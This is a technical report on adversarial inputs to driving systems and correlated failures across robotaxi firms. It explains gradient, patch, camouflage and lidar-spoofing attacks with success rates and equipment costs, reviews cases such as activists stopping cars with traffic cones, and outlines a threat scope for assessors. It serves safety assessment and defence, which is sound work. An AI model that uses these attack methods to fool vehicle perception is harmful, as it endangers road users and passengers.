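# Adversarial inputs against autonomous systems and the risk of correlated failure across firms

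## What adversarial inputs and correlated failures are

An adversarial input is a sign, pattern, signal or behaviour that an attacker chooses to make a trained machine-learning model err. The attacker needs no access to the system's software, because the input arrives like any other, through a camera, microphone, radar antenna or text field. Stickers on a road sign are the usual example. Much of the research literature uses the term "adversarial example". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines this as a modified sample that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave, and calls presenting one an evasion attack.

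Correlated failures are failures that occur together more often than independent failures would. Occasional, scattered breakdowns in one firm's vehicles are an ordinary safety problem. But if vehicles from five firms stop on the same afternoon because of the same adversarial pattern, demand for tow trucks, remote operators and insurers' reserves surges all at once, even if no firm's average number of failures per year rises.

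The definition does not require an adversarial input to be subtle or generated by computation. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers found 100 adversarial inputs among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing web pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the optimisation methods common in academic papers. An assessor who looks only for invisible noise would miss such inputs.

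### From the sensor to the brakes

To judge what an adversarial input can do to a vehicle, one has to know where the learned model sits. The classical driving system is a chain of modules, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) sets out in this order:

- Sensing. Cameras, lidar (ranging by laser), radar, ultrasonic sensors, wheel encoders, inertial units and satellite receivers collect raw data.
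- Perception. Software turns the data into a list of objects with their types, positions and speeds, and marks where the vehicle can drive.
- Prediction. Software forecasts where the other road users will be over the next several seconds.
- Planning. Software generates a safe and comfortable path for the vehicle.
- Control. Software converts the path into steering, throttle and braking commands.

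Any of the three middle modules can contain a learned model. Perception is the classic example, because nobody knows how to write a rule by hand that maps a grid of pixels to the word "pedestrian".

*A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) lists the spread of errors down this chain among the main weaknesses of the modular design. If perception misses a parked truck, prediction has no truck to forecast, planning draws a path through it, and control follows that path. The vehicle hits the truck even though the other three modules worked as designed. But a chain also offers several places to catch the error, for example when a radar echo contradicts the camera.

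Newer "end-to-end" systems join the modules into one trained model that maps sensor data to driving actions. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the term "overloaded" and applies it to systems whose learned parts and training objectives all centre on the final driving behaviour, whether or not separate parts remain. An assessor therefore cannot tell from the words "end-to-end" in a firm's documents whether the system still produces a list of objects that a second piece of software could check. The term does suggest that an attacker with a copy of the model could target the steering directly, without first making the system mislabel an object.

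Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the robotaxi operator's own account of its system, describes a learned component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. Another learned component, a vision-language model (a model that relates images to text), handles rare and complicated scenes. A decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate the vehicle's trajectory, which a separate onboard validation layer checks. Waymo (2026) still described the same split between a fast and a slow component. An input that fools one of the learned components must therefore also produce a trajectory that passes the check. The 2025 account doesn't report how often the check rejects a trajectory.

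The risk of joint failure depends partly on how similar the firms' systems are. *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, describes Waymo's work with vision-language models as close to how Tesla and Wayve describe their own systems, but notes that the model in Waymo's vehicles also contains the fast fusion component. Similar descriptions are weak evidence that the systems are alike, because two firms can draw the same diagram and train very different models.

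### Why a small change can cause a large error

Take the simplest model that can classify an image, a linear score. The model multiplies each input x (here the brightness of one pixel, from 0 to 1) by a weight w that training has fixed, and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If s is above zero, the output is "stop sign". Now let an attacker change every pixel by at most e. The most effective choice is to raise each pixel with a positive weight by e and to lower each pixel with a negative weight by e. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and the total movement is

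e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs. If the average absolute weight is 0.01, the absolute weights add up to 100, and with e = 0.01 the score moves by 1. To push the score down, the attacker reverses the sign of every change. A picture that scored 0.6 now scores −0.4 and the output is no longer "stop sign", although no pixel has changed by more than a hundredth of its range.

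Random noise of the same size does almost nothing to this score, because about half of the changes push it up and half push it down. If every weight has magnitude 0.01, changes with random signs typically move the score by 0.01 × 0.01 × √10,000, which is 0.01. The attacker's changes move it a hundred times as far. That ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows with the size of the image. A test with noisy or dirty images therefore gives little information about resistance to an attacker.

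Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed this linear explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They tested it on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. When they let each pixel change by a quarter of its range, the error rate rose to 99%. The digits are nearly pure black and white, and people could still read them easily even after a change this large.

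In a deep network, which has no single fixed weight for each pixel, the gradient takes the place of the weights. It lists how fast the model's loss (its measured error) grows when each pixel changes slightly. Training software already computes gradients, so anyone who holds the model can get this one with little computation. Goodfellow and colleagues changed every pixel by a small amount, e, in the direction of the gradient's sign, in one step. In their demonstration on GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, changing each pixel by about the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image altered the classification.

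For a deep network the gradient is accurate only close to the starting image, and one big step can overshoot. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps. After each one they computed the gradient afresh and clipped the image so that no pixel ever strayed more than e from the original:

new image = clip( current image + a × sign of the gradient at the current image )

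where a is the small step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied this method under the name projected gradient descent. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients alone will not do much better, though they allowed that rare, stronger inputs might exist which such a search does not find. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still treats the method as the standard benchmark attack. A model that survives only the one-step attack has passed an easy test.

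The linear sum gives a useful sense of scale but does not explain deep networks well. Many deep networks are made of pieces, and the output is exactly linear within each piece. If the linear explanation were exactly right, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found them in different pieces, with markedly more bends along the adversarial direction than along a random one. Vassilev and colleagues mention a rival explanation, that models rely on features of the data that predict the label well but do not match human perception. The cause remains unsettled, but a tester can run the attack and count the errors without knowing it.

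Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea of adversarial inputs to theoretical work in 1988 and studies of spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found that gradients give an efficient way to build such inputs. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) reported this in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper whose online copy is dated 2017. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) worked with deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. In one of their comparisons, a classifier still got 51% of handwritten digits right under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, but got none right after adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large. In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed them with a phone and found that a large fraction still fooled the classifier. This was an early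 step towards the physical patches that researchers now put in front of vehicle cameras.

### What the attacker knows about the model

The gradient methods assume that the attacker has white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model's structure and parameters. Few outsiders have that for a commercial vehicle. Vassilev and colleagues give the main reason to study this case anyway, which is that it shows how well a system withstands the worst possible adversary.

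With black-box access, the attacker does not know the model's internals but can often send it inputs and observe the answers. The attacker can estimate the gradient if the answers include confidence scores, or use slower search methods if they are only labels. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. They use the term grey-box for anything between white-box and black-box access, such as when the attacker knows the model's structure but not its parameters.

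An attacker can also target a model without querying it. The attacker builds the input on a surrogate, a model they can inspect, and relies on transfer, meaning that an input made for one model also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues measured this in 2013 on six small digit classifiers. Inputs made for one classifier caused error rates of 2% to 87% on the others, depending on the pair, so a transfer figure from one pair of models may not hold for another. This route matters more than the others for failure across firms, because an attacker who wants to hit five firms with one sign is unlikely to have all five models.

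### What falls outside the term

Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker inserts or alters training data so that the finished model is faulty. In one variety, the backdoor, the attacker poisons the training data and later shows the model a trigger pattern that sets off the planted error. The trigger looks like an adversarial input, but it works only because somebody tampered with the data or the model beforehand.

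Software intrusion means breaking into the vehicle, the cloud service or the update channel. An intruder who can send commands does not need to fool a model. Vassilev and colleagues leave such attacks to conventional cybersecurity, which has its own standards and tests.

Ordinary rare events differ from adversarial inputs because nobody arranges them to cause an error. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead, where the right response is to turn around or take another route even if the lane is physically clear. If somebody held up a large photograph of a burning car to stop traffic, that would be an adversarial input, even though the model might process the two scenes in much the same way. A firm can use the miles its fleet has driven to estimate how often a rare event occurs naturally. But an attacker picks an input because it causes the error, and can put up a second copy the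 next day, so a hundred million miles without a given failure are little evidence of how often it will happen once somebody tries to cause it.

### Two coins

Two fair coins tossed separately have a 1/4 chance of both landing heads. If the coins are glued side by side with the same face up, they land as either two heads or two tails, each with chance 1/2. The average number of heads is 1 in both cases, but gluing the coins doubles the chance of two heads.

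With rarer events the gap becomes much wider. Let "heads" mean that a firm's fleet suffers a serious failure this year, with probability p = 1% for each of two firms. If the failures are independent, both firms fail in the same year with probability 1 in 10,000. If the failures are glued together, it is 1 in 100. Real firms fall somewhere in between, and a correlation coefficient r, from 0 for independent to 1 for glued, gives the cases between:

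chance that both fail = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

At r = 0.5, the probability that both firms fail is about 0.5%, roughly fifty times what it would be if failures were independent. The expected number of failing firms is 0.02 in all three cases, so an insurer or regulator who only adds up each firm's expected failures can't tell how correlated they are. With ten operators instead of two, the worst years can differ far more between the cases.

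The definition applies whatever the cause. A snowstorm or an outage at a shared map service also produces correlated failures, so a cluster of failures is not in itself evidence of an attack.

### When one input could make several firms fail

Four things have to hold together before a single adversarial input becomes a failure across firms:

1. Many systems, belonging to several firms, meet the input.
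2. The input works on all of their models.
3. The error changes what the systems do, and does not stop at a wrong label inside the software.
4. No fix arrives in time, whether somebody removes the input, repairs the model or takes the vehicles off the road.

Published attack results usually address at most one of these four conditions. The 99% error rate on handwritten digits comes from one model whose parameters the attackers had, so it doesn't show that any of the conditions holds. The transfer figures from Szegedy and colleagues address the second condition, but for small classifiers. A validation layer such as Waymo's makes the third harder to meet.

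The first and fourth conditions are linked through time. If 200 automated vehicles pass a doctored sign each hour and a road crew removes it after three hours, 600 vehicles will have passed it. If the crew removes it after half an hour, only 100 will have.

The probability of a joint failure is the product of the probabilities of the four conditions only if each is estimated given that the earlier conditions already hold. Those conditional probabilities can be much higher than the stand-alone ones. Suppose that several firms license the same perception model. An input that works on one firm's vehicles then probably works on the others', the same wrong output reaches each firm's planner, and all of the firms wait for the same supplier to send a repair. If each condition had a stand-alone probability of one half, multiplying the four would give 1 in 16, about 6%, and the joint failure would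 look much less likely than it is.

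## Deciding which attackers and channels to consider

Whether many systems from several firms meet the same input depends on who places it and how it reaches them. An assessor should settle both before paying for any test. Otherwise, the whole test budget may go to finely computed patterns when the people most likely to interfere with the fleet would simply use a traffic cone. Thorough testing with cones could still miss a false positioning signal that could reach every car in a district at once.

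### Describing the attacker

Five things about an attacker affect which tests are worth running:

- Knowledge. White-box tests make sense if an insider, a thief or a state could plausibly hold the model, or if the firm built on a model that anyone can download. Other attackers must query the system or use a surrogate, and querying a robotaxi from the roadside is slow. Mission Local (2023) reported that activists saw about eight driverless cars in 45 minutes on one San Francisco cycle route. At that rate a thousand queries, roughly the upper end of what recent black-box techniques need, would take about 94 hours, and a passing car reveals little more than whether it stopped. For such a fleet, transfer from a surrogate is probably the more realistic thing to test.
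- Access. The attacker may be at the roadside, touching the car, riding in it, or supplying data to it. Someone who files a false road closure through a map service's public form is presenting an adversarial input. Breaking into the map company's server would be a software intrusion instead.
- Cost. This covers materials, people, time and the risk of prosecution. The cheaper the input, the more copies the assessor should allow for.
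- Skill. The assessor should rate the skill of the person who copies the input, because a design that took a specialist months to compute needs only a printer once somebody posts the file.
- Aim. What the attacker wants determines which failure to look for.

Pranksters and protesters usually want an audience, and a stopped car attracts one as well as a crashed car does. They also tend to publish their methods, which encourages others to copy them. The tests to run first are crude ones that use common objects and odd behaviour around the car, and they should mainly measure how long each car stays stopped.

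A fraudster who stages a collision to claim compensation needs one vehicle to make an error at a chosen moment without anyone noticing the cause. The assessor should test whether the error repeats reliably and whether an investigator could recognise the input from the vehicle's logs. Keeping the method secret limits exposure on any one day but lets it stay in use for longer.

Saboteurs usually target one firm, and a former employee may have a copy of its model. This justifies a white-box test of that firm's system, followed by a check of whether the resulting input also works on other firms' models, which the saboteur may affect unintentionally.

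A state might want several fleets to fail on a chosen day, and it can pay for surrogate models and transmitters and then wait. It seems sensible to assume access to every channel only when the attacker is a state. In that case, broadcast channels deserve the most attention, and the recovery plan should assume that tow crews and remote staff are already busy.

### Comparing channels by exposure

Exposure is the number of systems that encounter an adversarial input before someone removes it or fixes the model. Channels differ in what increases exposure and in whether the resulting failures happen at the same time.

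| Channel | What makes exposure grow | Timing of failures | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One altered sign | Traffic past one spot | One after another | A road crew |
| A design that strangers copy and print | The number of copiers | Scattered, unless copiers agree on a date | Each firm, by changing its software |
| A false positioning signal over an area | Vehicles in range that rely on the signal | Nearly simultaneous | Whoever finds the transmitter |
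| A corrupted map entry | Vehicles that load the map and drive there | On arrival at the place | The map supplier |
| Text or market data that many agents read | Subscribers to the source | Seconds to hours apart | The publisher |

Total exposure can mislead, because a sign that thousands of cars pass may never hold up more than a few at once. For a steady stream of traffic,

vehicles stopped at once = vehicles passing per hour × share that stop × hours each stays stopped

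Eight cars in 45 minutes is about 10.7 an hour. If a doctored sign on that route stopped every one of them for ten minutes, fewer than two would be stationary at any moment on average. Over a week the sign would affect nearly 1,800 passes, many by the same cars. In practice the operators' staff would probably notice the second or third stop at the same place and reroute the rest of the fleet.

If others copied the attack, fifty such signs on fifty similar routes would hold about 90 cars at a time and make rerouting much harder. But fifty people would have to put them up, and unless they acted on the same day, the early signs would be gone before the late ones appeared.

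A false positioning signal sent over a broadcast channel reaches every receiver in range at once, rather than one by one as traffic passes. Its effect depends on how much each vehicle relies on satellite positioning, which sensor tests would need to measure. The effect of a corrupted map is more staggered, because the supplier delivers the error to every customer but each vehicle errs only when it reaches the affected place. Software agents don't have to travel to encounter an attack, so ten trading agents that read the same false price can act on it within the same second.

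San Francisco's power cut of December 2025 gives some idea of how an area-wide condition affects a fleet, though it involved one firm and no attacker. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they also ask a remote worker for confirmation. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), cars stopped during the blackout and added to the gridlock. Waymo later blamed a spike in requests that created a backlog. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 remote workers each clear one request a minute. They would clear a single request in a minute, but would need 20 minutes to clear 400 that arrived at once. An attacker who could create a similar condition across a district would not need to fool any car for long, because the backlog would keep many of them waiting.

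### The traffic cones of 2023

In July 2023 Safe Street Rebel, an anonymous San Francisco group that campaigns against the dominance of cars, began a week of action before a state vote on robotaxi services. Its members stopped driverless cars run by Alphabet's Waymo and General Motors' Cruise by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. SFist's *Renegade group disabling self-driving cars with orange cones speaks out* (2023) describes television footage of the cars flashing their emergency lights and staying put until a technician arrived.

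A reporter from Mission Local went out with four members on the night of 8 July. Using cones they had picked up around the city, the members stopped a Waymo and a Cruise on one street and a second Cruise later. On their best night that week they stopped about ten vehicles, a few more than once. They tried to choose empty cars and avoid bus stops, though on 8 July they tried to put a cone on a Waymo with a woman inside.

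The activists stopped only a small share of the fleets. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*, an NPR report from August 2023, gives about 100 Waymos on the road at a time and 300 Cruises at night, so ten stops is about 2.5% of the cars. The activists said company crews could arrive within ten minutes. If the activists made those ten stops over an hour and a half, roughly the length of the 8 July outing, about one car was out of action at any moment. Twenty groups working at the same pace would have kept about 22 cars stopped at a time, probably with longer waits as the crews fell behind.

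The group urged others to copy its method, and one of its posts drew about 4.6 million views. It is unclear how many outsiders did so in 2023, because the NPR report attributes dozens of incidents to the group itself. Other people have used cones since then, but residents of the Phoenix area had used similar tactics in 2021, so a later case does not prove that someone copied the San Francisco group.

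It is also unclear whether a trained model erred. Neither company answered NPR's question about why a cone disables the cars, and a Waymo spokesperson told Mission Local that the activists' understanding of how the vehicles operate was "incorrect". Ziwen Wan, a doctoral researcher at the University of California, Irvine, told NPR that developers program such cars to be overly conservative, but he had studied open-source data, not these two firms. The software may have recognised a cone, or found something blocking its view, and stopped as its designers intended. If a deliberate rule stops the car, retraining a perception model won't help. The cause matters less for joint failure, because two firms with separate software responded to the same cheap object in the same cautious way. An assessor should therefore ask about similar stopping rules as well as similar models.

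Official figures do not show how often it happened. At a hearing on 7 August 2023, recorded in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Reporters' Transcript* (2023), Cruise reported 177 unexpected retrievals of stuck vehicles between 1 January and 18 July. It attributed 39 of them, about 22%, to "unwanted public interactions", a category that also covers slashed tyres and broken windows. Waymo reported 58 unexpected stops, but its count ended on 30 June, before the week of action, and covered only cars serving public riders. The activists preferred empty cars, so that count would have missed most of their actions even if it had run through July.

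### Other deliberate uses, and what the record could hide

Reports up to October 2026 add only a handful of robotaxi cases, and most are cruder than anything in the research literature.

- The nearest to a laboratory attack is a T-shirt. In 2024 Jason Carr, who makes online videos in Arizona, stopped Waymo cars by showing them a stop sign printed on his chest. Viewers objected that the car may simply have reacted to a man stepping into the road. Carscoops reports that he tried again from the pavement and the car still stopped. The entry in the incident database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024), carries a machine-written summary and adds little independent support. Anyone can print the design, however, which puts it among the copyable inputs.
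- In Denver one man boxed in Waymo cars with his own car and traffic cones and threw eggs at them. A Waymo investigator counted about 30 incidents, according to Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos*, and prosecutors declined to bring charges. He needed no skill and faced little legal risk, but he could trap only a car he had found.
- A cone also appears in a criminal case. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection with Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025) alleges that the defendant put one on a car's sensors in July 2025, among other acts that caused physical damage.
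- Behaviour can be the input too. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Self-Driving Vans Were Attacked at Least 21 Times in 2018* tells of a driver near Phoenix who drove head-on at a test van until it stopped. In a later case, two men stood in front of a Waymo and kept its passenger stuck in traffic while they harassed her, as 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic* reported.

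The largest deliberate disruption of this kind used ride orders and did not involve the cars' perception. In summer 2025 Riley Walz, a software engineer, got 50 people to order Waymos to the same dead-end street at the same time. The company disabled rides until the next morning, according to Fortune's *San Francisco tech prankster got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same street* (2026). KFI AM 640's *Tech Prankster Sends 50 Waymo Cars to San Francisco Dead End* (2025) puts the no-show fee at $5, so the stunt cost about $250 in fees. The cars did what their customers asked, so this was not an adversarial input, but it shows that a digital channel can gather 50 cars in minutes, whereas activists with cones reached ten in a night.

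None of these cases is a confirmed use of a computed adversarial patch, and none involved a single input stopping several firms' fleets at once. That is weak evidence of safety, because the record depends heavily on attackers who wanted publicity. A fraudster would keep quiet, and an operator might well record an unexplained stop as a software fault. Cruise put 54% of its retrievals under "product issues", and outsiders cannot check which incidents that category includes.

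Operators also have reasons to disclose little. After the 2025 blackout, Waymo cited trade secrets in declining to say how many of its cars had stalled (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). Police reports from 2018 described the company refusing to hand over video of attacks on its vans, though a spokeswoman said it did supply footage when it reported such acts. San Francisco's slides from June 2023, published by the county transport authority (SFCTA, 2023), state that the data collection California required captured none of the street incidents the city had been logging. By August, the city said it "doesn't know" how many unexpected stops had occurred (City & County of San Francisco, *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, 2023). After the vote, neither Waymo nor Cruise would say how many cars activists had coned, though Cruise told Electrek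 (2023) that incidents had declined.

An assessor should therefore treat the public count as a minimum and ask each operator for its own log of stops. These cases also come from robotaxis on American streets, so an assessor of satellite positioning, maps or market data should look at the incident records of industries that already depend on them, such as aviation and shipping for positioning.

### A scope statement for a robotaxi operator

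The entries below are for a hypothetical operator with 300 cars in a city where two rivals run 200 more. The left-hand column can stay the same for other systems.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure of concern | At least 20 cars from two or more operators immobile at the same time for over 15 minutes, or any collision |
| Attackers | Protesters and pranksters first; fraudulent claimants; a former employee; a state for broadcast channels only |
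| Assumed knowledge | None for cones and behaviour; a surrogate for printed designs; the full model for one worst-case test |
| Channels | Objects on or near the car; copied designs; false positioning signals; false map entries and closure reports |
| Exposure | One sign: 10 passes an hour × 15 minutes stopped = 2 or 3 cars at once. Forty copies: about 100. Positioning signal: all 120 cars in range at peak |
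| Left to others | Server and update intrusions (security team); mass bookings (ride-platform team) |
| First tests | Common objects on a closed course; a printed design made on a surrogate; simulated loss of positioning for 120 cars, with normal remote staffing |
| Evidence and gaps | Own stop log, with each cause checked again; rivals' counts requested, and entered as "unknown" if they refuse |
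| Review | After each major software release, a change of supplier, or a widely shared video of a new method |

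## Testing cameras and other sensors

A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, excluding reaction time. To make such a car hit a pedestrian, a hiding attack has to keep the pedestrian undetected until the car is that close, because one clear detection at 40 metres may be enough for it to stop. An appearing attack needs much less, because a few false detections just ahead can trigger hard braking.

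The meaning of a success rate per picture therefore depends on whether the attack has to work in every picture or only in one. Suppose the car's camera takes 10 pictures a second, which gives 30 pictures between 70 and 20 metres. If a pattern hides the pedestrian in 90% of pictures, and each picture is independent of the others, the chance that it works in all 30 is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If another pattern creates a false pedestrian in only 10% of pictures, the chance that it works at least once is about 96%. Real pictures aren't independent, since a pattern that fails at 30 metres will often fail at 29 too. Driving software also usually ignores an object that appears in a single picture. A tester should therefore ask for the success rate at each distance and the longest unbroken run of successes, because an overall average shows neither.

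### What the camera attacks alter

- Stickers and posters on signs. The sign stays in place, and the pattern changes the label that the model assigns to it. A fair test begins where the sign is only a few pixels wide and continues until the vehicle passes it. It also includes a sign with ordinary stickers of the same size, because dirt and graffiti cause some misreadings anyway.
- Patches that hide or create objects. A detector reports an object when its confidence exceeds a threshold. A patch on a coat or a truck can push the confidence below the threshold, and a patch on a wall can push it above the threshold where there is no object. The test needs a plain patch of the same size for comparison, since covering part of a pedestrian makes detection harder whatever the cover looks like.
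- Altered lane markings. Paint, tape or a patch that looks like dirt shifts the line that the vehicle follows. The useful measure is how far the vehicle moves sideways before a driver, or a second system, could correct it.
- Projected or displayed images. The attacker can change the pattern while the vehicle approaches and switch it off afterwards, which leaves investigators little to find. Some cameras pick up infrared light that people can't see. Sunlight weakens a projection, so the test should cover noon as well as night and use the vehicle's own camera. In the physical test in *Beyond Crash* (2026), researchers showed patches on a phone screen to a vehicle that they had programmed to go straight. Its steering followed the changes between "left", "straight" and "right" patches in both of the places where they tried it.
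- Vehicle camouflage. The pattern covers the whole body of a car, so part of it faces the camera from any side. The test needs a full circle of viewing angles and every camera that feeds the model.

### Patterns that survive real viewing

Tilt, distance, shadow and blur alter every pixel of a printed pattern, and minor changes can be enough to spoil an attack. According to Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, some researchers had concluded from this that physical attacks were no real threat. A method called expectation over transformation largely removed the obstacle. The attacker stops looking for the pattern that works best in one picture and looks for the pattern p with the lowest average of

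L( model( t(x + p) ), y )

over many random viewing conditions t. Here x is the clean image of the sign, y is the wrong label the attacker wants, and L measures how far the model's answer is from y. Each t is a simulated change of angle, distance or brightness.

Suppose pattern A has losses of 0.1, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 in four viewing conditions, and pattern B has 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Pattern A has a much lower loss in the first condition, but its average is 1.9, compared with 0.75 for B, so the attacker keeps B. A gradient search like those used for digital images then improves the pattern step by step. Morgulis and colleagues drew a new batch of random conditions at every step, so the search covered tens of thousands of simulated views. Attackers commonly add two penalties, one for colours that a printer can't reproduce and one for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

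In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Traffic Sign Recognition*, Woitschek and Schneider (2023), researchers at the car-parts supplier ZF, measured how often altered signs fool a sign classifier. The classifier labelled 94.2% of clean signs correctly under simulated changes of angle, size, colour and background noise. Using full access to the model, they then altered a stop sign and tested it under 1,000 random combinations of the same changes. The classifier labelled it "stop" in 0.4% of cases and "speed limit 60" in 98.2%. When they could see only the classifier's output label, their best pattern still produced "speed limit 60" in 95.8% of cases.

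These rates are close to a best case for the attacker. The patterns could cover the whole sign at any strength, the views were simulated, and the researchers tested with the same kinds of change they had used to build the patterns. Those changes did not include rain on the lens or a low sun. A fair test should include conditions the attacker probably did not simulate, and report those results separately.

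### From altered stop signs to camouflaged cars

The best-known physical demonstrations date from 2017 to 2021. In 2017 researchers put stickers on a stop sign that caused a classifier to mistake it for a speed limit sign. In 2019 Morgulis and colleagues drove a production car past printed signs, and its sign recognition system misread them. In the same year Tencent's Keen Security Lab used small stickers on the road to make a Tesla on Autopilot steer towards the oncoming lane. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes a later road-patch attack that caused lane-centring systems to leave their lane within the time a driver needs to react. The two tests on production cars used software that is now seven years old.

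Newer studies test newer models but don't always measure what an assessor needs. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) optimised one patch on two object detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They pasted it onto the centre of the objects in ordinary photographs and measured mean average precision, a score that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. On one large photo collection, the average score across three detectors was 50.5% with plain white patches and 28.3% with the optimised patch. On SSD, the third detector, which they had not used in the optimisation, the scores were 52.1% and 32.1%. The comparison with white patches matters because a drop measured from uncovered photographs would also include the effect of covering part of each object.

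The physical part of the study is much weaker. Zhu and colleagues printed patches, put them on vehicles and people, and photographed them indoors and outdoors. They describe the success rates as consistently high but provide only sample pictures, with no rates or distances. The pictures are good evidence that a printed patch can work, but little evidence about what happens when a car is approaching at speed.

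*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), which tested patches that people wear, also has a problem with distance. It followed better practice by running 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle, but found the strongest effect at 1 to 1.5 metres. A car at 50 km/h covers 1.5 metres in about a tenth of a second. The result may still matter for a delivery robot or a security camera in a doorway. Twenty trials are also few, since even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate of about 86%.

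Much of the newer camera software merges the pictures from all the vehicle's cameras into an overhead map of features, called a bird's-eye view, and detects objects on that map instead of in each picture separately. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, designed a camouflage against this kind of software. In a driving simulator, they computed the map with and without a car in the scene, then adjusted the car's paint until the two maps differed as little as possible at the car's position. The car takes up only about 3% of the map, and the attack had almost no effect when they compared the whole maps instead.

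In simulation, the camouflage cut the average precision of the model it was optimised on from 0.618 to 0.191, while an existing patch that covers only part of the car cut it to 0.601. For the physical test, the researchers stuck the printed pattern onto a full-size Audi and photographed it with a rig of six cameras. They took 150 samples each for normal paint, their own camouflage and an older one designed for single-camera detectors. They then measured what share of a model's detections in normal paint each camouflage prevented. Their camouflage prevented 49.6% on the model it was optimised on and between 42% and 64% on three others. The older camouflage prevented between 29% and 43%.

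A success rate near 50% on one car is a serious result, but it is limited as evidence about vehicles on the road. With at most 150 samples, sampling error alone is about 8 percentage points either way. Lyu and colleagues also counted a detection only if the predicted box overlapped the true one well enough, so some "undetected" cars may have had a misplaced box that would still have made a vehicle brake. The effect also varies widely with distance. In simulated tests at one of six angles, average precision was 0.001 with the camouflaged car at 40 metres, 0.404 at 25 metres and 0.641 at 15 metres. The last figure is no worse than the overall score for normal paint. Finally, the pattern fits one shape of car, so an attacker would have to optimise it again for another vehicle type.

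Patches can also affect end-to-end planners, which have no separate object list to corrupt. *Off the Rails* (2026) added a single patch design to recorded drives and fed the altered recordings to these planners. For one planner, the share of cases with an unsafe time to collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. The study simulated the patch rather than printing it, so camera and lighting effects remain to be tested.

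### False and missing lidar points

A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return. The distance to an object is the speed of light multiplied by the delay, divided by two, so if a pulse comes back 100 nanoseconds late, the object appears 15 metres farther away. An attacker who shines laser pulses into the sensor can replace true delays with false ones. *ATLAS* (2026), a collection of simulated lidar attacks, divides them into point injection, which creates false objects, and point removal, which hides real ones. Neither requires knowledge of the perception model.

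To create a false object, the attacker has to know where the lidar is pointing at each instant. This is possible with older units, which scan in a fixed pattern. Many newer ones vary the timing of their pulses at random, and *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, presented in 2025) reports that this defeats injection that depends on synchronising with the scan. An attacker can still remove a real object without synchronising, by swamping the true returns with a rapid stream of pulses. Some newer lidars also check the interval between pairs of pulses and discard returns that don't match, a feature called pulse fingerprinting. Manufacturers added both features to stop lidars interfering with one another, and the protection against attackers is a by-product.

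Aiming used to be the main practical obstacle. An error of one degree misses by about 1.7 metres at a distance of 100 metres, and the target is a small sensor on the roof of a moving vehicle. In earlier roadside and laboratory tests, the target had moved no faster than 5 km/h. Sato and colleagues built a device that detects the infrared light the lidar emits, uses a motor to track the lidar, and fires at it from the roadside. The device cost about $2,300, and the laboratory instruments and laptop that ran it added about $11,400, though they say cheaper parts could replace the most expensive instrument.

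They tested it on a straight, flat private road against a car driving at up to 60 km/h, with a pedestrian standing two metres from the lane. The device started aiming at about 110 metres. The results below are for two newer lidars at 60 km/h and include how often the detector found the pedestrian without an attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Lidar A: attack success | Lidar A: detected without attack | Lidar B, with fingerprinting: attack success | Lidar B: detected without attack |
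|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |

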